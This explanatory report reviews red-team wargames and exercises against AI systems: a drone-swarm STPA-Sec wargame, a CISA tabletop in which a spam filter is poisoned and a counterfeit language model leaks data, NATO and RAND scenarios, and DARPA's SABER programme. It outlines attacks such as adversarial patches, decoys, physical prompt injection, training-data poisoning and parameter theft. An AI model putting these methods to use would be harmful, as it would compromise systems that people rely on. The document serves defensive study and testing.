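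An attacker also can't learn from a conceptual architecture which controller makes a decision, and some attacks depend on that. When Poh compared centralised and decentralised collision avoidance, some dangerous scenarios occurred under only one arrangement. Without reconnaissance, Red could rely only on attacks that work under either.

### The losses and hazards on each list

Both teams named the same four losses, but in a different order. Blue listed death or injury first, then loss of equipment, failure to defend the base, and loss of sensitive information. Red listed loss of sensitive information first, then failure to defend the base, death or injury, and loss of equipment. If Blue spent its budget in the order of its own list, it would protect sensitive information last, even though that was Red's top priority.

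The hazards also overlapped, though Blue sometimes used two entries where Red used one.

| Blue's hazards | Red's closest equivalent |
|---|---|
| A drone flies too close to other objects in the air | A drone is too close to other aircraft |
| A drone flies too close to terrain | A drone is too close to the ground or to objects |
| The system reports enemy activity that isn't there; the system fails to detect real enemy activity | A drone cannot accurately collect and report mission data |
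| The system transmits on an insecure channel; the system releases information to someone unauthorised | A drone cannot protect mission data |
| The enemy captures a drone | A malicious actor gets physical access to a drone |
| None | A drone becomes uncontrollable |

Walsh and colleagues think the overlap makes sense because hazards don't depend on how engineers build a system. By the same reasoning, Blue's knowledge of the design gave it no advantage at this stage, and Blue missed the possibility that a drone could become uncontrollable. *Mission Aware Cyber-physical Security* (2017) used STPA-Sec to analyse a drone reconnaissance mission, and had already listed losing equipment or lives through loss of control as an unacceptable loss. Blue might have noticed the gap by checking its list against earlier analyses of similar missions.

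An omission this early affects every later step of the analysis. Several of Red's attacks could plausibly make a drone uncontrollable, including radio jamming and one that Red called "navigational helplessness". Blue might still have thought of jamming for another reason, but nothing in its analysis prompted it to ask what else could take a drone out of its operator's control.

### Three ways to prevent an alert

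Walsh and colleagues describe in detail three attacks meant to cause the same unsafe control action, in which a drone issues no alert even though an unidentified person is present.

**Disguise.** Red reasoned that drones at a military base must ignore the base's own soldiers or they would constantly raise false alarms, so it dressed its fighters as friendly forces. Blue's design identified friendly forces by AprilTags, which are printed markers similar to QR codes. A fighter in a stolen uniform would have no tag, so the attack failed.

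Red could devise this attack without inside knowledge, just by realising that the system must somehow tell friend from enemy. But the ruling covers uniforms, and Red could have responded by copying a tag, which is only a printed pattern. Blue would then have needed a way to detect two soldiers with the same tag, or a tag in the wrong place. The slides give only one attack, one set of defences and one outcome.

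**Adversarial patches.** Red's fighters wore printed patterns intended to hide them from the vision model. Blue considered two defences. One was adversarial training, in which developers add correctly labelled attacked images to the training data. The other was processing each image to disrupt the pattern before the model receives it. The outcome was "practical red teaming required", meaning the players couldn't settle the matter by discussion.

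This was a sensible ruling, because the answer depends on the model, the camera, the drone's height and the light. A team could settle it by printing several patches, having volunteers wear them while walking towards the fence, and counting the missed alerts with and without Blue's defences. The team could at least use the paper exercise to choose which attack to test and which defences to include.

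**Luring the drone away.** The drones automatically investigate sensor readings that could come from either an intruder or something harmless. Red created such readings in one place to draw a drone off its planned route while the real threat approached elsewhere. Blue had no defence, and the attack succeeded.

The vision model makes no error in this attack. The signature is ambiguous and the drone investigates it as its designers intended, just as the assistant in the convoy example correctly recommended the only road without felled trees. A more accurate model might dismiss some decoys sooner, but the drone would still have to investigate the convincing ones. Blue could instead require a second drone to cover the gap whenever the first leaves its route, but Red's list also includes an attack that counters this by triggering investigations by two drones at once.

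It is less clear how Red knew that the drones leave their routes to investigate. The behaviour isn't among the five responsibilities, and a different design might keep every drone on its route and send a guard to look. A real attacker could perhaps discover it by releasing a few animals near the fence and watching the drones. An alert defender might notice, so this reconnaissance should count as a step in the attack path with its own chance of failure.

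### What the totals mean

Red proposed 21 attacks. Twenty were relevant to Blue's system, and Blue had not anticipated 11. Ten of the 21 succeeded at least in part, apparently three fully and seven partially, and the rest failed.

The three outcomes add up to 21 and have no category for undecided cases, so the patch attack must be counted in one of them, although nobody knew whether it would work. A physical test might reduce the ten successes to nine if the attack was counted as a partial success, or raise them to 11 if it was counted as a failure. The slide that names the attacks lists only 20. The missing one may be the attack that turned out to be irrelevant, but Walsh and colleagues don't explain the difference.

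Judging by their names, about five of the 20 attacks aim directly at an AI model. They include the patches, a prompt injection in the physical environment, and false alarms that corrupt the language model's memory. Nine concern flight and navigation. For example, Red proposed stretching wires less than a millimetre thick across the drones' path and using mirrors to cause false readings in the laser sensors that help the drones avoid collisions. The remaining six include disguise, the decoys and a plan to overwhelm the operator with alerts from many drones at once.

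Only some of these results were observed. The two teams wrote down losses, hazards and attacks, so anyone with both sets of notes could check how far they agree. The notes also mostly show whether Blue had anticipated an attack, although someone has to decide how closely two descriptions must match. The rulings on whether attacks succeeded are judgments about hypothetical events, because no one flew a drone at a mirror or tried to hide from a camera. In most cases, the slides include neither the reason for the ruling nor a definition of partial success.

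Walsh and colleagues ask whether Red or Blue won, which can't be determined from the totals. A real attacker can choose which attack to use, so Blue could stop 18 of the 21 attacks completely and still lose the base to one of the other three. But an attack that succeeds on paper may require equipment or preparation that a real attacker doesn't have, and the slides give no cost or probability for any attack.

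### Testing the five findings

The first of Walsh and colleagues' five conclusions from the exercise is that systems theory effectively directs red teams towards high-value losses. Red did start from losses, and the three detailed attacks could plausibly defeat the base's defences. But Red ranked the loss of sensitive information first, and none of the 20 named attacks is obviously about obtaining information. Some might do so indirectly, for instance by making a drone come down where the enemy can collect it. Even so, the list looks more like a broad search for ways to disrupt drones than a focused attempt to obtain information.

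They also conclude that a red team with black-box knowledge can use Poh's method to identify a system's essential responsibilities and the unsafe control actions associated with them. The five matching responsibilities support this. But the method doesn't account for every attack on the list. Attacks on laser sensors or on a language model's memory depend on the system having those parts, which Red must have guessed or already known. Poh evaluated the method as a design aid, and found 19 benefits and drawbacks of the two air traffic arrangements where earlier literature had found nine. That is little evidence of how well an outsider can use it to guess at a finished system. A better test would give several red teams different amounts of information about the same design and compare their attacks.

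The third finding is that STPA-Sec gives red teams a more complete view of the system, including how its parts depend on one another. The variety of the attacks and the success of the decoys fit this claim, since someone testing the vision model alone would have had no reason to try decoys. A more complete view would also answer the criticism by Majumdar and colleagues that AI red teams overlook the wider system around a model. But the exercise had no second red team without STPA-Sec for comparison. Jamming and GPS interference are familiar threats to drones, and an experienced electronic warfare officer would probably have listed both without drawing a control structure.

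According to the fourth finding, STPA-Sec enables blue teams to anticipate attacks and develop defences. Blue anticipated ten of the 21 attacks, so the method helped, but it left Blue unprepared for more than half of what one red team thought of. The published totals don't show whether anticipating an attack helped Blue stop it. The ten successful attacks could all have been among the 11 that Blue didn't anticipate, which would mean Blue stopped every attack it prepared for. Or they could have been the ten that Blue anticipated, with the other 11 failing for other reasons. The disguise and the decoys suggest something closer to the first case, but to show it, Walsh and colleagues would need to publish the outcome of each attack and whether Blue anticipated it.

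Blue's omissions may also reflect the analysts' skill. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) drew lessons from auditing a US government project that used STPA. Young co-created STPA-Sec and is not hostile to the method. They advise teams to consider training and an experienced facilitator. For projects with serious consequences, they would require certified practitioners and formal approval by a lead STPA engineer. With only one blue team, nobody can tell whether it missed the uncontrollable drone because of a weakness in the method or an oversight that a facilitator would have caught.

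The last finding, that wargames help identify which defences need further research or testing, has the best support. With the patch attack, for example, the players found an attack that mattered, named two possible defences and recognised that they couldn't judge either. This conclusion doesn't depend on the other rulings being right. It also suggests that a team could first play many attacks cheaply on paper, then run physical tests only where the players can't agree or the losses would be severe.

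### Other wargames with AI systems

Few published wargames resemble this one, because AI usually has a different role in them. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), AI was part of the equipment. The RAND researchers adapted a commercial tabletop wargame, changing its rules and engagement statistics to represent combat vehicles that were remotely operated or fully autonomous, or that used AI to help their crews understand the situation around them. Blue and Red fought company-sized battles with these vehicles in two experiments.

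Fixed rules produce more consistent rulings than case-by-case judgment, and another group can replay the game with different numbers. But the rules also contain the designers' assumptions about how well the AI works, so players can learn how such vehicles might change a battle but can't discover a weakness in the AI that nobody wrote into the rules. The drone-swarm players were free to propose anything, which made the decoys possible but also made the rulings harder to check.

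*Red Kraken*, a wargame report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes something closer to an attack on an AI system. An AI agent played China against the United States. It first disrupted the contracted logistics that the US military depends on. By the third move, while the US side was still trying to defend a wide range of targets, the agent turned to undefended AI-enabled logistics software. It attacked the data and workflows that the software used to forecast demand, schedule cargo and allocate scarce transport. Its targets included training data, model inputs, supplier connections and the keys that let programs use one another's services.

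As with the decoys, the attacker did well by finding something the defenders had left uncovered. The CSIS game simulated a whole military campaign, where players must divide their attention among many systems. The blue team in the drone exercise had only one system to protect, so it probably had an easier task than most real defenders.

Outside the United States, recent published work tends to use AI to run or improve wargames. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes Frontlines of Rasputitsa, an experiment the centre held in Norway in November 2025. The organisers used AI in every part of a wargame at once to test whether people and AI could work together on it. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports on an American-run game in which an AI-powered adversary took part in an Arctic conflict between NATO allies and Russia. The organisers tested whether the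 AI could pursue coherent goals over several turns, respect limits on escalation and behave in ways experts found realistic. They hoped it could ease the shortage of human analysts who can play the enemy. Those analysts are also expensive and bring their own biases. Neither game treated the AI as the system under attack.

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) has also produced scenarios that could support such a game. Its *AInception scenario and storylines* documents work for a European Defence Fund project on AI tools that detect and respond to cyberattacks on military operations. The project uses scenarios to give the tools a realistic military setting, and simulations to produce data for developing and evaluating them. A red team could use the same scenarios to attack the tools themselves, for example by triggering so many false alarms that defenders stop trusting the tools.

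*Cyber-Physical War Gaming* (2017) suggests how to make a claim about anticipation easier to test. It proposes a live game at the US Army Research Laboratory in which a red team of moderate skill would try to stop an automated industrial process. A blue team would defend the plant and its connected corporate network, while a white team would train the players, keep score and archive the data. The researchers would then compare the attackers' recorded actions with a security model's predictions.

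The plan involved no AI and required a working network, which costs more than a set of diagrams. But Blue could make the same comparison in a paper wargame with almost no extra work. It would list the attacks it expected, give each a probability, and seal the list before Red started. The white cell could then count the matches using a rule both teams had accepted beforehand.

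## Tabletop exercises: talking through an attack on an AI system

In a tabletop exercise, the attack usually follows a script, unlike in the drone-swarm wargame, where the red team could propose any attack it liked. The focus is therefore on how the defenders respond.

### How organisers run the discussion

A facilitator reads out an inject, such as "The help desk has had 40 complaints about fake invoices since nine o'clock", gives the participants a few minutes to respond, and then reads the next one. Good injects resemble what staff would see at work, so the participants hear about the complaints but not the attacker, and have to work out the cause themselves. Organisers can also hold back an inject, such as the date of the supplier's last software update, until somebody asks for it.

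Facilitators press for specifics. If a manager says "we would switch the software off", the facilitator might ask who can authorise that at eight in the evening and what everyone would use instead. Note-takers record the gaps that emerge. These might be in detection, because no one would have noticed the problem before a customer complained, in authority, because nobody present has the power to decide, or in communication, because someone at the table knew a fact that a colleague needed an hour earlier.

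A scripted attacker can't react to the players' decisions. Suppose the security team responds to the first inject by resetting every password, but the next inject has the attacker using a stolen one. The facilitator must then ask the players to assume that the attacker had another way in, which can annoy people who have just made the right decision. Organisers can write alternative injects for the most likely decisions, but each one adds work and may go unused. But a script ensures that the group reaches the hard decisions within an afternoon. The exercise tests how well the defenders are organised, and the organisers assume that the attack works.

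### The CISA exercise of June 2024

In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. CISA's partnership with industry, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), led the four-hour exercise, which brought more than 50 AI experts to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. They came from the FBI, the NSA, the Department of Defense and other agencies, and from companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA and Palantir.

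In CISA's scenario for that day, a spam filter retrains on data an attacker has poisoned. Phishing emails then get past the filter, and a counterfeit language model leaks company data. The clues arrive over several days. New government players join late, without the information earlier players received.

An invented example shows why such a sequence is hard to recognise. A wholesaler of building materials buys its spam filter from a supplier that retrains the filter every weekend, partly on emails customers marked as "not spam". An attacker opens a customer account with the supplier, sends itself thousands of fake invoices in one style, and marks them all as "not spam".

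| Day | What the players hear | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Staff report 40 fake invoices, against about ten on a normal Monday | The filter retrained on Saturday and now accepts the attacker's invoices |
| Tuesday | Two people have typed their passwords into a fake login page | The attacker reads their email and learns which AI assistant the company uses |
| Wednesday | The supplier reports that the filter is running normally | The software has no fault and is applying what it learned from the poisoned data |
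| Thursday | A builder asks why a rival firm has the wholesaler's price list | Emails have sent sales staff to a fake copy of the assistant, which passes on whatever they paste into it |
| Friday | Officials join the discussion after two more companies report leaks | Both companies use the same filter supplier |

On Monday, an ordinary wave of phishing is a sensible first guess, because the number of phishing emails varies from day to day and the filter shows no error message. Staff see only the emails that get through. Suppose 1,000 phishing emails arrive on a normal Monday, the filter stops 99% of them, and staff report the other ten. Forty reports could mean that 4,000 emails arrived and the filter worked as usual, or that 1,000 arrived and it stopped only 96%.

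The help desk can't distinguish these cases by counting complaints. The security team could check how many phishing emails the filter blocked, which would be 3,960 in the first case and 960 in the second. But the supplier may hold that log, and someone has to think of asking for it. Running last month's phishing emails through the filter might not help, because the attacker taught it to let through only one style of fake invoice, so it would probably still block the old emails.

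By Tuesday, the security team has an explanation that seems complete. It resets the two passwords, warns the staff and deletes the emails. These steps are right, but they don't fix the filter, so the next batch of emails will get through too. The sales director and the lawyers then handle Thursday's leak, and they have no obvious reason to connect it with Monday's invoices. To make the connection, someone has to notice that the link to the fake assistant came in an email the filter should have stopped.

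The officials join late because companies tend to call the government once they are sure that something serious has happened, so the officials first hear about a leaked price list. They would probably warn other companies about the fake assistant. To warn them about the filter, they would also need the supplier's name and the date it last retrained the filter, which a lawyer reporting a leak is unlikely to mention. Organisers can recreate this by keeping the officials out of the room until Friday's inject, then noting whether they ask about the earlier days and whether anyone tells them.

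### What CISA published about the lessons

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the exercises' objectives, which included examining how companies respond to a multistage AI incident, finding weaknesses in government and industry response plans, and assessing what information American and international participants needed from one another. The list doesn't include results, such as which clues the players missed or how long they took to suspect the filter.

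CISA's press release came out the day after the first exercise, which left little time for analysis. It quotes representatives of ten companies, who praise the event and the cooperation behind it, but none of them names a weakness that the exercise exposed. One lesson the scenario suggests is that a company should probably record each time its spam filter retrains and count what the filter blocks, but neither account reports that the players in Reston reached that conclusion.

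CISA planned to use the lessons in a playbook to help governments and companies work together on AI security incidents. The second exercise tested a draft with AI companies and with critical infrastructure organisations that were adding AI to their operations. Giving players a draft is a good way to improve it, because they may find an ambiguous instruction or discover that nobody knows which agency to call first. CISA published the playbook in January 2025 as guidance for organisations that voluntarily share information about AI incidents. Its page on the exercises doesn't identify any passage that changed because of them.

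The first exercise also left little time for each participant. Four hours shared among 50 people is less than five minutes each, even before subtracting the opening and closing speeches. Several participants worked for companies that specialise in AI security, such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI, and would probably suspect a poisoned filter sooner than a wholesaler's help desk would. The critical infrastructure organisations in the second exercise may have been more typical of those who first notice such an attack.

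### NATO and a drone attack in the Baltic

When states are involved, an attack on an AI system can also affect decisions about war. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, reports on a study by the Atlantic Council, a think tank, with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. The researchers first read public documents and interviewed experts. They then held a closed workshop in Washington, where policy experts and scholars tested the researchers' assumptions in two scripted discussions. Finally, the researchers described possible futures. Kunertova mentions no opposing team.

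One workshop scenario described a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones, in numbers meant to overwhelm the defences. The participants considered seven possible responses and ranked them by how likely each was to escalate the conflict:

- **First:** diplomatic action and electronic warfare, such as jamming, often in parallel.
- **Second:** conventional strikes, cyberattacks, and directed-energy weapons such as lasers and high-power microwaves.
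- **In the medium term:** economic sanctions, which the participants considered too slow for an immediate response.
- **Least likely and most escalatory:** a nuclear weapon designed to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The participants agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

The ranking seems to combine several questions. Kunertova introduces it as an order of escalation but also calls diplomacy and electronic warfare the most preferred responses. Sanctions come later because they are slow. A response with little risk of escalation may still do nothing to stop the drones. It would have been clearer to ask the participants separately how dangerous, how fast and how effective each response would be.

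More importantly, AI is the attacker's weapon in this scenario, so the discussion shows something about how experts would respond to AI-enabled drones but very little about whether they would notice an attack on NATO's own AI. Organisers could change that by adding an earlier stage in which, for example, Russia flies harmless drones along the border for weeks, until NATO's warning software and the people who read its alerts treat them as normal. Kunertova recommends exercises in which troops have to tell routine probing from preparations for a mass drone attack, with ambiguous data, degraded sensors and attempts to manipulate the AI's inputs. The troops would learn to question the software without slowing down too much.

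The study asked its experts how an enemy would attack military AI. They named four likely actions: blinding the sensors on surveillance platforms, spreading misinformation that the algorithms can't fit into a pattern, cutting undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. They considered people the most vulnerable part of an AI system, followed by data and algorithms, then computing power. People fall for phishing emails and lose skills when they hand tasks to machines. No one tried any of the attacks, but the experts' opinions fit the story of the wholesaler, whose staff gave away both the passwords and the price list.

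### Possible futures as settings for an exercise

Kunertova's three futures depend on whether AI gives militaries a real advantage and whether it makes their adversaries feel more threatened. In "guarded opportunism", which she considers the most plausible, AI gives militaries an advantage without making their adversaries feel more threatened. Cable cuts, intrusions into data centres and disinformation become routine, and Russia sabotages AI infrastructure across Europe. Better engineering and training help NATO's members detect attacks and recover from them, but NATO depends on national governments for some kinds of cyber operation, so it may respond slowly in a crisis. Hostile propaganda also portrays NATO's AI systems as killer robots to turn voters against them.

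The second future, "brave new world", is less likely but more dangerous. AI gives militaries an advantage and adversaries feel threatened, while training and security practices fall behind. Autonomous weapons may fight one another too fast for people to intervene. Large outages become more common, and Russia repeatedly damages the electronics in NATO command posts. Some governments resume nuclear tests to study how electromagnetic pulses affect electronics. In the third future, "minority report", AI brings no decisive advantage, but exaggerated claims about it frighten governments into a race anyway.

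These futures could supply the setting for a tabletop exercise, though nobody could play them as written because they don't specify a mission or an attack path. A facilitator could turn the slow response in "guarded opportunism" into an inject in which NATO's surveillance software fails at two in the morning and only one member state can investigate. The players would then have to say whom they would wake and what they could do in the meantime.

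### RAND Europe's five scenarios

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) examines how attacks on AI in military systems and critical national infrastructure could affect strategic stability, which roughly means how little reason rival states have to start or escalate a war. The UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office commissioned the study, and RAND Europe published it on 29 September.

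The researchers analysed five scenarios to illustrate the range of possible consequences. RAND describes this as an analysis and mentions no players, so the scenarios were probably cases for a written argument rather than a game against a live opponent. This approach lets researchers cover several crises without assembling dozens of officials for each. But they have to decide for themselves how a government would react, without players who might do something they didn't expect.

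RAND found that an AI system's vulnerability can weaken a country's defences before anyone attacks the system. If an adversary believes, even wrongly, that it could blind Britain's surveillance software, British threats will worry it less, and allies may start to doubt British promises. RAND also found that attacks on AI may favour the side that strikes first, and that wider access to attack methods gives governments more suspects, including non-state groups.

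Another finding concerns countries whose commanders use the same systems to communicate with and control both conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker who means to disrupt only conventional operations could accidentally disable part of the nuclear command, and the country under attack might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack.

Participants in Kunertova's workshop thought that using AI in an attack doesn't by itself make a nuclear response more likely, and that the target, the damage and the casualties matter more. This sounds more reassuring than the previous finding, but the two are compatible, because the danger of an accidental attack on nuclear command would come from its target. Kunertova also accepts that the speed and opacity of AI make accidental escalation more likely.

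RAND and Kunertova differ more in their advice. RAND recommends clear red lines and channels of communication with adversaries, to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. Kunertova wants NATO's members to agree on thresholds but keep the precise thresholds secret, along with how sensitive AI systems work. Secrecy might deter an enemy who can't predict the consequences of an attack, or it might lead the enemy to cross a line it didn't know about. Organisers could explore this by having one team play the adversary and running the exercise twice, first with public thresholds and then with secret ones.

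*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three RAND Europe exercises with live players, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members. The exercises concerned the risks that AI poses and its misuse in cyberattacks, so they are only loosely comparable with exercises about an attack on an AI system. Because the officials played ministers rather than their own jobs, they practised weighing up a national crisis but might not have discovered problems in their own departments, such as having no record of when software changed.

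### Telling an attack from a malfunction

RAND warns that governments may struggle to distinguish deliberate attacks from ordinary malfunctions, because AI models are fragile and fail even when nobody attacks them. Kunertova has the same concern about complex military systems, and adds that an attacker could pass off its actions as an accident or a loss of control. A government might therefore retaliate for a software fault, or spend a week trying to repair what it thinks is a fault while the enemy uses the time.

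According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had combined signals intelligence with public data. The article presents this as a risk of mixing sources and doesn't blame an enemy. But an enemy who wanted to cause such a confrontation could try to plant false records in the public data, and the analysts might see the same warning.

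Some invented numbers show how much judging whether a failure is an attack depends on what officials already believe. A coastguard's software suddenly stops reporting tankers near one port, while everything else works. Suppose that in a calm year, 20 out of 1,000 software failures are attacks and the rest are malfunctions, and that 80% of attacks but only 10% of malfunctions affect just one type of ship in one place. That gives 16 attacks and 98 malfunctions with this pattern, so the chance that the coastguard is under attack is 16 in 114, or about 14%.

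In a crisis, attacks might account for 200 of the 1,000 failures. The same pattern would then appear in 160 attacks and 80 malfunctions, so the chance of an attack would be 160 in 240, or about 67%, even though the evidence from the software hasn't changed. The higher figure is reasonable if enemies attack more often in a crisis, but if officials assume this only because they are frightened, they may retaliate for a malfunction.

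Better records would help the officials more than further argument. Suppose the coastguard has a log that reveals unauthorised changes to the training data, and that such changes occur in half of attacks but only 1% of malfunctions. If the log shows a change in the calm year, about eight of the 16 attacks and one of the 98 malfunctions remain possible, so the chance of an attack rises from 14% to about 89%.

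Kunertova's recommendations would make such records more useful. She advises NATO to separate the periods when a model is training from those when it is in use, vet the data it receives, and limit who can change its parameters. Engineers could then narrow down when bad data entered the system and who had access. She also wants NATO to be able to diagnose its own failures while hiding from enemies how its systems work. This may be difficult because the same secrecy can prevent engineers from finding a fault.

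A tabletop exercise can test this judgment directly. The organisers could give two groups identical injects about the missing tankers, but tell one group that relations with the neighbouring country are good and the other that the neighbour's fleet has just left port. If the second group blames the neighbour without asking for more evidence than the first, the organisers have found a weakness that would be hard to see in a single session.

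### Checking the players' answers

The players' answers are enough to settle some questions. If the wholesaler's IT manager and its head of sales each expect the other to decide whether to switch off the filter, responsibility is unclear, and no further test is needed. If someone asks for the retraining log and the administrator finds that the supplier deletes it after seven days, the log is missing in reality as well as in the scenario. The organisers can also tell for certain when a diagnosis is wrong, because they wrote the cause themselves. If every player still blames ordinary phishing on Thursday, the group has misattributed the attack, at least when the clues arrive in that order.

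Some answers in a tabletop exercise are untested. An engineer who promises to restore last week's filter within an hour may never have done it, so the organisation should time a restoration on a quiet evening. Players may also describe what the procedure requires rather than what they would do when tired and under pressure.

The exercise leaves the attack itself untested. The wholesaler's organisers assumed that the supplier would accept a new customer's labels, that a few thousand emails would be enough to change the filter, and that sales staff would trust a copy of their assistant. An engineer could test the second assumption by retraining copies of the filter on different numbers of poisoned emails and counting how many fake invoices get through each time. Even if the filter resisted the poisoning, the company would still need to add the missing log and clarify who is responsible, because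 a faulty update could also let the invoices through.

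## Live exercises with military AI systems

In a live exercise, the red team has to carry out its attack on working equipment, so the organisers can measure results that participants in a tabletop exercise would have to assume. For example, to find out whether an enemy could stop a driverless supply truck, an army could send the truck across a training ground ten times without interference and ten times with a red team trying to stop it along the route, then compare the journeys.

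The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research on new military technology, has a detailed public plan for tests of this kind in its two-year programme SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). DARPA wants to build a red team that specialises in AI and have it attack a driverless ground vehicle and then a drone. No results appear to have been made public by late October 2026, so outsiders can examine little more than the design.

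### From the laboratory to the battlefield

According to DARPA's *SABER* programme web page, researchers showed as early as 2014 that they could manipulate an AI model if they controlled its input. Later work covered poisoned training data, printed patches and stolen models. Researchers usually worked in simulations or closely controlled physical settings, and DARPA says that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. It therefore considers the security risks of AI on the battlefield largely unknown.

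DARPA's solicitation to companies, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains that laboratory studies tend to leave out obstacles a real attacker would face. Researchers often start with a copy of the model's parameters and full control over every image it receives. An enemy would have to steal the parameters or do without them, and then find a way to get the altered image in front of the model. In the field, the camera and its target also move, the light and weather vary, and glare can wash out a printed patch that worked well indoors.

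DARPA treats laboratory results as an upper bound on how well these attacks work. This assumption is reasonable for a single attack such as a patch, because rain and glare will rarely help it. It is less convincing for a whole system, because an enemy in the field can combine several methods or use decoys, as Red did in the drone-swarm wargame.

In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a slide presentation for prospective contractors, Bastian (2025) goes further and claims that operational red teaming of AI does not exist. Bastian was making the case for SABER as its programme manager, and he could not have described classified work at a public event. The narrower claim about battlefield systems is easier to accept. Criminals have fooled commercial phishing filters in everyday use, but those filters don't have to operate in physical conditions such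 as rough terrain and rain.

### Attacks along the whole pipeline

In the SIGNAL Media interview *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complained that security work had concentrated too much on the model. SABER's red team may attack anywhere along the pipeline that produces the model and feeds it data. On a diagram of this pipeline, Bastian marks eight points of attack, which fall into five groups.

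| Part of the pipeline | What Red could do there |
|---|---|
| Surroundings | Change scenes that will become training data, or place misleading patterns where the system will meet them |
| Sensors | Interfere with the sensors or with the data they send |
| Stored data | Enter the database and poison the training examples |
| Model | Alter the model, or probe it to learn how it works |
| Model in use | Degrade the data that reach the model during a mission |

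Red can attack in four ways. Physical attacks, such as camouflage and decoys, change the scene that the sensors observe. Adversarial-AI attacks compute inputs that a model will get wrong. Cyber attacks get Red into computers along the pipeline, and electronic warfare uses directed energy to disturb sensors and radio links. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian says that researchers know various ways to attack AI-enabled systems but haven't fully explored how an enemy could combine them.

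He outlines one attack on the drone that combines jamming with misleading its sensors. The drone's AI lets it finish its mission when an enemy jams the radio link to its pilot, so jamming alone would achieve little. But jamming also removes the pilot, so an enemy who then misleads the drone's sensors only has to deceive the AI. DARPA calls such an attack path an "AI kill chain".

In another example from DARPA's solicitation, an attacker gets into the store of data that developers use to retrain a vehicle's vision model, and alters the data so that the model does worse in one particular environment but still performs well on test ranges. In SABER, DARPA doesn't guarantee that Blue will retrain its model on the poisoned data, so Red, like a real attacker, can't count on this attack working.

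In SABER, DARPA lets the red team get in by any route but requires it to do its damage through the AI components. The team may steal the model's parameters to prepare a better attack, or alter them so that the vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly. This rule keeps the exercise from becoming a conventional cyber test. An enemy would not be bound by it, so a vehicle that withstood every attack in SABER would still need a conventional test as well.

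The restriction is looser than it sounds. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a prospective contractor asked about attacks that leave the AI's output correct but make the system fail by exploiting a weakness in the software that uses it. DARPA accepted such attacks, provided they had the intended operational effect. By the same reasoning, a good decoy might count even if the vision model describes it accurately.

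### A ground vehicle and a drone

SABER has two exercises, one for each type of machine.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Blue's goal | Drive across country to a set point without a driver | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission despite electronic warfare |
| Red's goal | Slow the vehicle or stop it | Make the mission fail |
| Measure | Average speed | Share of missions completed |
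| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, radar and lidar, which measures distance with a laser | Cameras and perhaps thermal imaging |
| Planned place | Seattle | West Point, New York |

Both machines use discriminative AI, which interprets data, for example by labelling an object as a rock or a bush, rather than generating text or pictures. DARPA chose this type of AI because it expects near-term military systems to use it widely. The programme does not cover language models.

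The ground vehicle's perception software locates the vehicle, labels its surroundings and builds a three-dimensional map. Planning software then estimates which ground the vehicle can cross and how certain that estimate is. Red attacks the perception software, which affects the planning indirectly. A cautious planner would probably slow the vehicle when certainty is low, so Red might reduce its speed without making the perception software label a bush as a rock. Extra sensors make this harder, because a printed pattern that confuses a camera may not affect the distances that a lidar measures. DARPA warned applicants that they would have to deal with several sensors.

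Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives DARPA a baseline. In the other three, it also uses the contractors' new techniques. DARPA wants to test whether a red team with these techniques can assess a system more effectively than one without them.

Familiarity could account for some of the improvement, because by month nine the team will know the vehicle far better than it did in month one. A second team that kept the old tools throughout would separate the effect of familiarity from that of the new tools, but the published plan doesn't include one. Bastian also expects the ground vehicle to face increasingly difficult terrain. DARPA would therefore need new runs without red-team interference at every experiment, or it might credit the red team with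 problems caused by the terrain.

DARPA plans to vary how much Red knows, from white-box access through grey-box and black-box to hidden-box. A grey-box attacker knows part of how the system works. DARPA doesn't define hidden-box access, but presumably the attacker can't even query the model, like the armed group in the convoy example. The solicitation rules out giving Red passwords, ready-made backdoors or the model's parameters before an attack, so for the white-box runs, either DARPA later relaxed this rule or Red has to steal the information first.

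Comparing these levels could help the vehicle's owners decide what to protect. If Red halved the speed with the parameters but cut it by only a tenth without them, keeping the parameters secret would help a good deal. If Red reduced the speed almost as much without them, the owners might do better to spend the money on the sensors.

### Who attacks, who defends and who judges

DARPA divides the work among three groups. Contractors develop the attack techniques, and one of them combines the techniques into a single toolkit. The Blue teams, which already have government research contracts, provide the vehicles and drones. A government team, which may come from national laboratories and research centres, designs the exercises, carries out the attacks with the contractors' help, and evaluates the results.

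The government team is therefore both the red team and the white cell. This matters less than it would in a paper wargame, because reading a vehicle's average speed takes little judgment. But somebody still has to decide which costs to count, when timing starts, and how to weigh speed against cost. Because the team may include several institutions, DARPA could assign these decisions to people who take no part in the attacks.

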